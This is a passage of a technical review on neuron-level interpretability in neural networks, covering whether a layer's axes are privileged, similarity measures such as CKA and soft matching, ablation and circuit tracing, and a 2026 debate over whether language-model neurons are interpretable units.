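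Retraining could not undo the damage from the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating later layers did more harm than rotating early ones. These results agree with those of a similar experiment by Godfrey and colleagues. A trained layer therefore depends on its own axes, but another training run might have produced different axes that work equally well.

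Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of separately trained networks to maximize the total covariance between partners. The match was far from perfect and stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Two untrained networks with random weights matched better than two trained ones, except at the smallest widths.

If averaging the weights of two wide networks produces a network that performs well, this does not show that their neurons correspond, because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights. Such averages had seemed to be evidence that wide networks share a common set of neurons, since the averaged network often performs nearly as well as the originals when the neurons of one are first reordered to match the other. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also worked better in wider networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks was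 random.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reached a more favorable conclusion. For networks of equal size, their score is the average correlation between neurons after the best one-to-one pairing. For networks of unequal size, each neuron's match can be divided among several partners, but all neurons in the same network must have equal total weight. This prevents a large network from looking similar to everything. Suppose network Z contains all the neurons of networks X and Y, which have nothing in common. Matching each neuron in X and Y to its best partner in Z would give both networks a perfect score, whereas soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

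Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activations gradually from its own axes to random ones, and measured the match with the other network at each step. The match was best in the original axes and declined gradually as the rotation increased. This was true in early and late layers, for networks of the same design with different random starting weights, for two different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images.

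The two studies used nearly the same measure but different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which differ in what they represent as well as in their axes. Untrained neurons might match well only because many of them respond to the same simple properties, such as brightness. Khosla and Williams changed only the axes, so their study better tests whether the axes matter. Brown and colleagues' result shows that neurons from separate runs are only partly similar, so someone who has interpreted one network cannot assume that the next one contains the same neurons.

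A layer's axes seem to depend on what it receives from earlier layers, as well as on the task. Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of frozen early layers from the first. Freezing only two blocks made the neurons in the later layers of the two networks match much better. The same happened in convolutional networks and in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches.

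*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) makes the same comparison in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. For each neuron, it finds the highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracts the highest correlation with any direction in a randomly rotated version of that model's layers. The average difference is the neuron's excess correlation. The subtraction is necessary because, among thousands of random directions, at least one will correlate fairly well by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same baseline to follow neurons through training and counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

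In the residual stream, by contrast, McCann's transfer of SAE dictionaries between models showed that a rotation can improve the match. In the largest of those models, at most 8 percent of an SAE's latents had activations that correlated above 0.5 between models in the original coordinates. The fitted rotation raised this to between 15 and 51 percent, depending on the layer.

### Shared axes in networks and brains

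Neuroscientists ask the same question about biological neurons, and Khosla and Williams developed their measure partly for neuroscience. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and fewer resources for the wiring to later stages.

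In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that rewarded either a high or a low soft-matching score with a layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks rewarded for a high score classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But soft matching also depends on what information a layer contains, so the networks rewarded for a low score may have been less accurate because they had to represent different information. The experiment would isolate the effect of the axes only if both groups were equally similar to the reference network up to a rotation.

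*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that two networks must share axes under certain conditions. Suppose one network applies ReLU to x₁ and x₂, and another applies it to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Before the ReLU, the two layers differ only by a rotation. Afterward, the first network's outputs bend where x₁ or x₂ is zero, and the second's bend along the diagonals. A weighted sum of the second network's outputs cannot bend where the first network's outputs do. So if every neuron contributes to the next layer, the two networks' next layers cannot be equivalent up to a linear map.

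The theorem states that if two networks are equivalent up to a linear map both before a nonlinearity and at the input to the next one, the neurons used for the task must correspond one to one, apart from their order and scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input falls on both sides of zero and the next layer depends on its output. If a task cannot be solved with fewer than m used neurons in a layer of d neurons, at least m/d of the neurons must match.

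Real networks are never exactly equivalent, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants in the version of the theorem for approximate matches. They extend the result to transformers, where it covers MLP neurons and the attention layers but not residual coordinates. They suggest that *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, an audit of dozens of vision models, got a negative result for vision transformers because its tests compared residual coordinates.

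None of this shows that the shared axes are meaningful to people. Two networks could share polysemantic neurons, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no apparent meaning.

### Similarity measures that ignore the axes

Many studies compare networks with measures that cannot detect any of these effects. A common one is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of the matrix X hold one network's activations for one input, after subtracting each neuron's average over all inputs. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs. With L as the corresponding matrix for the other network,

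CKA = Σ Kₐᵦ Lₐᵦ / √(Σ Kₐᵦ² · Σ Lₐᵦ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs a and b. Rotating the first network's activations replaces X with XQ and K with XQQᵀXᵀ. Since QQᵀ = I, this is XXᵀ again, so CKA stays exactly the same. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, the CKA between the original layer and the rotated one would have been 1, the highest possible value, although the rotated layer detected 80 percent fewer concepts.

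Other measures discard the axes in different ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Any rotation |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Distances or correlations between inputs | Any rotation if it uses distances; with correlations, any rotation that keeps the all-ones direction fixed |
| Procrustes distance | Activations after the best-fitting rotation | Any rotation |
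| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Weighted sums of neurons, chosen to correlate as well as possible | Any invertible linear map |
| Soft-matching correlation | Single neurons after the best pairing | Reordering, and rescaling neurons by positive factors |

Khosla and Williams use the first layer of AlexNet to illustrate the problem. When its 64 filters are displayed as small images, many are visibly edge detectors. After a random rotation, hardly any edge detectors remain, yet CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

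Researchers have justified such measures on the grounds that the next weight matrix can absorb any invertible change of coordinates. Khosla and Williams object that this overlooks the nonlinearity. Ignoring rotations is reasonable for the residual stream, but for neurons, CKA can be high whether the two networks have identical neurons or neurons with no counterpart in the other network.

A low CKA also does not show that the neurons differ. Duplicating some of a network's neurons and halving each copy's outgoing weights preserves the network's function and axes, but the copied neurons now count twice in every dot product, which changes K. Yamins and Nayebi show that such duplicates can make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different under RSA, and that CKA has the same weakness. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing networks. Their theorem would also let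 researchers infer matching neurons from linear similarity, but only if the researchers measured it on both sides of a nonlinearity and knew how many neurons the task requires.

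## Ablating single neurons and tracing circuits through them

A neuron can respond to plural nouns in every text and still have no effect on whether the model writes "is" or "are". To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with another value, then see what changes.

### How an ablation works

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron helps a language model match verbs to their subjects. To test this, they first choose a measure of the behavior, such as the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for "are" minus its logit for "is" after the words "The parents". They then run the model again, overwrite the neuron's activation, and let all later layers compute as usual from the changed value. The neuron's effect is the change in the measure, averaged over many sentences.

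Researchers commonly replace a neuron's activation with zero, its mean over a dataset, or its activation on another random input (resampling). These can give quite different results. Suppose the activation is 4 after singular subjects and 6 after plural ones. Replacing it with the mean, 5, removes the difference. Resampling gives 4 or 6, so about half the sentences keep their original value and the rest get the other value. Zero is below both values, so later layers may respond as if every subject were more singular than any real one.

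Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, with activations a and a′ and midpoint m. Replacing a with the value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the other input. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 5 for singular subjects, which makes the signal five times as strong, and −5 for plural subjects, which makes it five times as strong and reverses it. With the standard methods, the data determine the dose, and pairs with a small difference tend to get a large dose.

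A drop in performance after ablation shows that later layers depended on the neuron's activation being different from the replacement value. It does not show what the neuron represents, or even that its activation carries information about the input, because the model may depend on the activation as a constant, as it does with massive activations.

### Single units in image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to study why some networks generalize better than others. They forced networks to memorize by shuffling some of the training labels, then set more and more units to zero in random order. In general, networks that had memorized more lost accuracy sooner. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst.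 Setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because a ReLU unit is often at zero and may rarely be near its mean.

They also measured each unit's selectivity for its preferred class:

selectivity = (mean for that class − mean for the others) / (mean for that class + mean for the others)

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage ablating it caused. The correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on small photographs. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

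Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that overall accuracy had hidden the effects of ablating single units on particular classes. In a network that classified scenes into 365 categories, one unit responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop in any class tended to be greater for more selective units.

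The largest of 365 per-class changes will usually be above zero by chance, so Zhou and colleagues used a baseline. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing a random direction harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, which is evidence that the network's own axes matter.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

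Ablating one neuron can have almost no effect even if the model uses it. If 100 neurons each add 0.05 to a logit difference of 5, removing any one leaves 4.95 and the model gives the same answer, so testing them one at a time gives 100 negative results. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the most important units for a class one after another. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

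Training with dropout can make the problem worse. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so a network cannot rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the layer they were studying, information about each class spread over more units, and ablating a single unit did much less damage.

In a layer without a privileged basis, ablation runs into the same problem even if a concept has only one direction. Setting a coordinate to zero removes each feature's component along that axis. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, this component is typically about 1.6 percent of the feature's length, so the ablation removes a small part of every feature. The researcher can still measure an effect, but can't tell from the result that the coordinate was an arbitrary unit to test. Ablating enough coordinates will erase the concept, but it will also damage unrelated ones.

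### When other components compensate

Later parts of a model can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy and incomplete compensation for single attention heads. An ablation can therefore make a component seem less important than it is in the intact model.

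Ahmad and colleagues argue that this apparent repair is often a by-product of suppression that happens in the model all the time. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 2, for a net contribution of 3. Ablating the first neuron removes the 5, but it also stops the later neuron from subtracting 2, so the logit falls by only 3. The later neuron appears to compensate for the ablation only because the signal that triggers its subtraction is gone.

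They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a very large effect. Giving them their activations from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. Ahmad and colleagues then changed these neurons by graded doses and measured the contribution E of 81 later units, including neurons and parts of attention heads. They fitted a straight line to each:

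E = own contribution + γλ

Most units responded linearly to the dose, and the fitted lines predicted the results at intermediate doses reasonably well. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat at first and then rise. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units and negative for 52 of them, which means these 52 opposed the signal in the intact model. But the researchers had chosen the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and they studied only one kind of question with a one-word answer, so the proportions may be quite different for other units or tasks.

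### Neurons with several roles

If a neuron has two roles, ablating it to remove one also disrupts the other. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuronLens, a method meant to limit this disruption. It assumes that each concept occupies its own range of a neuron's activation. For each concept, NeuronLens computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation, and sets the activation to zero only when it lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ.

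They use "neurons" to mean entries of a layer's hidden state, which this report calls residual coordinates. They tried to make models fail on one class of text, such as sports news, without affecting the others. They ablated the 50 percent of coordinates in GPT-2, and the 30 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, with the largest activations for that class. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

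| Model and dataset | Target class, whole coordinates | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole coordinates | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
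| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Ablating ranges removed the target class about as well as zeroing whole coordinates did, and reduced the damage to other classes by up to 14 points in GPT-2 and 25 in Llama. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to about 8, whereas zeroing whole coordinates raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8.

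Llama nevertheless lost 48 to 66 points on classes the intervention was not supposed to affect. One reason may be that the ranges overlap more than their separate peaks suggest. If two concepts have the same standard deviation and their means are three standard deviations apart, a range extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of one mean still includes 31 percent of the other concept's activations.

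The improvement also does not show that the coordinates are natural units. If two classes have different average activation vectors, their averages differ along almost any axis, so ranges could help in a rotated basis too. Repeating the experiment after a random rotation would show whether the original axes have any advantage.

### Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest

Since ablating single neurons misses those that work together, researchers also look for circuits, which are small sets of components that jointly produce a behavior. They test a circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues considered neurons too polysemantic to be useful parts of circuits, so they built theirs from SAE latents. Arora and colleagues questioned that view using the benchmark from that paper.

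The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement. Each sentence has a counterpart that calls for the other form of the verb, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Harder versions put other words in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have". The measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. With M for the whole model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside it, and ∅ for a model with all the candidate units ablated, the two scores are

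faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is an average over sentences, and ablated units are set to their mean activations. If the whole model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Completeness detects backups because it stays high when other neurons can produce the behavior without the circuit.

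A circuit can score well and still be a wrong explanation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons suppress the behavior on balance. A circuit can therefore score exactly 1 because it omits helpful and suppressive neurons whose effects cancel. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that searching only for small circuits with high task performance can produce misleading explanations.

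### Estimating effects with gradients

Llama 3.1 8B, the main model Arora and colleagues studied, has 458,752 MLP neurons, far too many to ablate one by one on every sentence. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once. It multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences, v − v′, by the gradient ∂m/∂v, the rate at which m changes with v.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect levels off. Suppose m rises with v until v reaches 1 and then stays constant. If v′ is 0 and v is 2, the gradient at v is 0, so the estimate is also 0, although going from v′ to v raises m by 1. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the gradient along the way from v′ to v. Here the average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. Arora and colleagues used ten points along the way, so each estimate took ten backward passes through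 the model.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only one. It treats parts of the computation as constants while calculating the gradient. For example, the SiLU activation function multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor at its current value. It does the same with the attention weights and the number that normalization divides by. In a gated MLP, it also halves the gradient through the entrywise product, because otherwise both factors in a product such as 3 × 2 would receive credit for the full 6, and the contributions would add up to 12.

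Jafari and colleagues tested RelP by comparing its estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations, using a task in which the model predicts who receives an object in a sentence about two people. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, while those from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006.

RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on which tokens later heads attend to. But Arora and colleagues used RelP only to rank neurons and evaluated the resulting circuits in the unmodified model, so a poor ranking should make the circuits look worse rather than better.

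### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neuron activations with circuits made of MLP outputs, which the down projection computes from those activations. With IG, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Switching to RelP closed the gap with SAE latents, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two. Neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits in Gemma 2 2B, and substantially smaller in Gemma 2 9B. They were also the smallest when the researchers replaced ablated activations with zero instead of the mean.

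They suggest that neurons do better because the elementwise nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis, which MLP outputs lack. This is plausible because, in the down projection, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation, and that vector generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. Preserving one neuron's contribution in the output therefore means keeping nearly every coordinate, along with the contributions of all the other neurons.

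In an appendix, they show that IG scores are more widely spread and have more extreme values for neuron activations than for MLP outputs, so a few neurons can account for most of the effect. The top-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly over the model's layers, while the top-scoring coordinates of MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two. These statistics explain why choosing the highest scores gives small neuron circuits, but not why the scores are so concentrated. The two representations also differ in size as well as in their axes, because a neuron layer has 3.5 times as many entries as the MLP output. A more direct test would be to rotate the neuron activations at random and trace the circuits again. If the privileged basis is responsible for the circuits' small size, they should become much larger.

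The appendix also lists the neurons in a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons at the subject tend to encode the noun's grammatical number, and neurons in late layers at the last word tend to encode the verb's form. Other automatic labels, such as one about production processes in the chemical industry, have no obvious connection to grammar.

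### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can reach "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had found evidence of this intermediate step in another model, using learned features instead of neurons.

The tracing method selected 257 neurons, of which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, four for the ideas "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas" and two for the outputs "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, but scaling each of the other five changed it in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example,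 made the model name the capital of a different state.

Across 50 questions of this kind, rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could usually change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model therefore uses this neuron to get from the state to its capital, though the experiment does not test whether the neuron has other roles in other texts.

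The six groups leave out most of the circuit. The researchers chose 23 neurons by hand and removed 12 others that scored highly on every dataset and at many tokens. We may learn little about this particular question from those 12 neurons, but their high scores suggest that the answer depends on them. In the agreement task, the circuit also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

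Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group in words.

Automatic descriptions can miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Across 10,000 addition problems, one neuron in layer 21 contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in 1, but its description mentioned only the word "and" in lists. The researchers found its role by comparing its contributions across all the sums, and they found similar neurons for every other final digit. They found no neurons in the same search that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, so the final-digit neurons are unlikely to be due to chance.

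## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are interpretable units

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an automated study at OpenAI the same year, only about 1.7 percent of neurons qualified as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

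Results like these led many researchers to give up on neurons and train separate networks, such as SAEs, to find more meaningful units. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon. Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued this in an October essay. Colleagues at Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic followed with measurements in November, and critics replied within weeks.

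### One neuron and three claims

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who lists the inputs that activate the neuron would call it polysemantic because these subjects are unrelated, but one who looks at what it adds to the model's output would say that it does one thing. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

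People who call neurons interpretable may be making any of three claims. The first is that a single concept covers everything a neuron does in every text. The "John" neuron meets this standard if "the next word is John" counts as the concept, but not if the concept has to describe the subject of the text. The second, weaker claim is that a neuron contributes one concept each time it fires, though the concept may vary. The third is that the model needs only a small share of its neurons to process any one token, whatever those neurons represent.

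Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. In the toy network with ten rare features and five neurons, each feature activates two neurons, so each neuron responds to four features. When only one feature is present, only two neurons are active, and each has a single cause. Someone who measured only how many neurons were active, or how many features were present at each firing, would see no sign that all of the neurons are polysemantic.

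A neuron's output is more revealing because it is always a multiple of the same vector, added to the residual stream. If the neuron serves four features, it pushes toward all four outputs every time it is active, and the rest of the network has to cancel the unwanted ones.

### Cammarata's second look at the old examples

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata defends, as a working hypothesis, a version of the view that each neuron represents one concept. He begins with the evidence that had convinced him of the opposite. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

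Another standard example was a circuit in the same network that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the circuit is not an example of superposition, which requires that the network can still recover the feature. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

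Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools for examining them. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This counts against the theory that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest versions.

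This need not contradict the toy models, in which features occurred independently and had nothing in common. Merging such features into a broader concept would be of little use, so a network can represent more of them only by sharing neurons arbitrarily. Real images contain many related features. Still, because the retrained networks differ from the original, their clean neurons can't show what the original's neurons were doing. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed the least intelligible neurons he could find. He reports that they had spread into neighboring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

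He calls this process recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated responses, but watching the neuron during training reveals the connection.

People can find a connection between almost any two things. A fair test would show judges some sets of responses from a single neuron and others from different neurons, without telling them which is which, and ask whether the responses in each set are related. If judges found connections nearly as often across different neurons as within one, those connections would be poor evidence. Evidence from training partly avoids this problem because it shows the order in which a neuron's responses appeared.

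For modern language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Activations in a gated MLP can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate neuron pole. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look somewhat cleaner. A neuron that responds to one subject with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations counts as two poles with one main function each. If 90 percent of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main function in 81 percent of neurons, but many of those neurons could still have two functions, one for each pole.

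The figures also depend on the threshold below which the auditor ignores activations. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this dependence and advises against relying on a single score. The audit's tools also affected the results. Because they used only the preceding text, they attributed some unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron and did not show that it was often detecting that "boat" came next.

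*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's estimate could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because a list of every neuron's main function would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

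### Descriptions that predict activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues replaced some of these judgments with predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and defined a neuron's role by its connections. For each context in which a neuron fires, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

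Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, so their position is closer to a few describable roles per neuron than to one concept per neuron.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. A model given only a neuron's description was 95 percent accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fired. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

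Telling a neuron's texts apart from random ones is an easy test for a description. If a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description says "American states", the description would still distinguish most of the neuron's texts from random ones. Only passages about other states would expose the error. If text written to fit a description strongly activates the neuron, the description includes something that activates it, but other things may activate it too.

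Simulation is a more demanding test. The model predicts the neuron's activation at each token from its description, and the researchers replace the real activations with these predictions. A vague description would do poorly because it would give the wrong activation at many tokens. Counting only strong activations, Tigges and colleagues recovered 73 percent of the loss that perfect simulation would. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect simulation could undo all of that increase, recovering 73 percent would mean undoing 0.0073.

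The SoLU evaluation had the same limitation, but Tigges and colleagues have a better reason to focus on strong activations because they measured how much the weak ones matter. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The more strongly a neuron fired, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the researchers could describe it.

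These results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what Goodfire's dataset contained and proposed harder material, including nonsense, attempts to make a model break its rules, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post gives no experimental results, so it doesn't show that neurons behave differently on such texts.

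However, Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the same residual coordinate seemed to have different meanings on different datasets. The text that Goodfire's models wrote goes beyond the original corpus, but its purpose was to confirm the descriptions. Finding a neuron's unknown roles would require texts chosen without regard to its description. This matters for safety because a monitor has to work on the unusual inputs that an ordinary corpus may lack.

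### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap concentrate on what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron with activation a and column w in the down projection adds a·w. In a gated layer, a is the product SiLU(g)·u, where g and u are two numbers computed from the stream. SiLU(g) never falls below about −0.28, so strong activations usually require a positive g, which Shone and Dunlap describe as an open gate. The sign of u then determines the sign of a. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w, and someone who interpreted w itself would get the neuron's role backward.

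Since w is a list of thousands of numbers, a researcher needs some way to express it in words. An older method, the logit lens, sends a vector x from the middle of the model directly through the final normalization N and the output matrix U:

logit lens: scores = U N(x)

As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, this finds the token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. But a vector from an early layer may affect the output mainly through those layers.

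The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, takes this into account. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement in simple terms: nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves. Averaging the response over many positions and prompts gives a matrix for that layer, which can then translate any vector w into scores for tokens:

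Jₗ = average of ∂x_final / ∂xₗ

J-lens: scores = U Jₗ w

Suppose w points in the direction for "Texas", and later layers typically respond by adding half as much of the direction for "Austin". The J-lens then gives a high score to "Texas" and a lower one to "Austin", whereas the logit lens detects only "Texas". Apart from the normalization, the logit lens is the J-lens with Jₗ set to the identity matrix.

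The arbitrary axes of the residual stream don't affect the J-lens. Rotating the stream by R changes w to Rw, Jₗ to RJₗRᵀ and U to URᵀ. The product URᵀ·RJₗRᵀ·Rw is still UJₗw, because each RᵀR cancels. The J-lens can therefore interpret a neuron's output without assuming that single residual coordinates mean anything. The axes it relies on are vocabulary tokens, which have meanings.

An average response can be a poor predictor of the response to a particular text, and the average itself can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens weights all positions equally, although the gradients at some of them are very noisy. Their improved J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. The result is still one matrix per layer, but it more reliably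 reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. Even a noiseless lens would express everything as scores for tokens, so it would be less useful for concepts that have no corresponding token.

### What neurons add to the stream

Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that a neuron contributes one concept each time it fires, and it is better evidence against superposition than a count of active neurons would be. A neuron that served four unrelated features, like those in the toy network, would have added all four outputs whenever it fired.

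The result doesn't rule out weaker forms of sharing. If a vector points mainly toward one concept and slightly toward 50 others, the highest token scores may all come from the main concept, even though the many small overlaps could add up to a considerable effect. Deciding whether two concepts are unrelated also takes some judgment, as it does in Cammarata's audits.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This second finding counters the concern that the same vector means one thing early in the model and something else later. The result is plausible because a vector that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless later layers cancel it.

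They describe this as neurons writing "in an approximately fixed basis". The claim is that directions keep their meaning from one layer to the next. That would be just as true if someone rotated the whole stream, so it doesn't support the idea that single residual coordinates are meaningful. It does allow neurons in different layers to be compared directly, without first working out how to translate between them.

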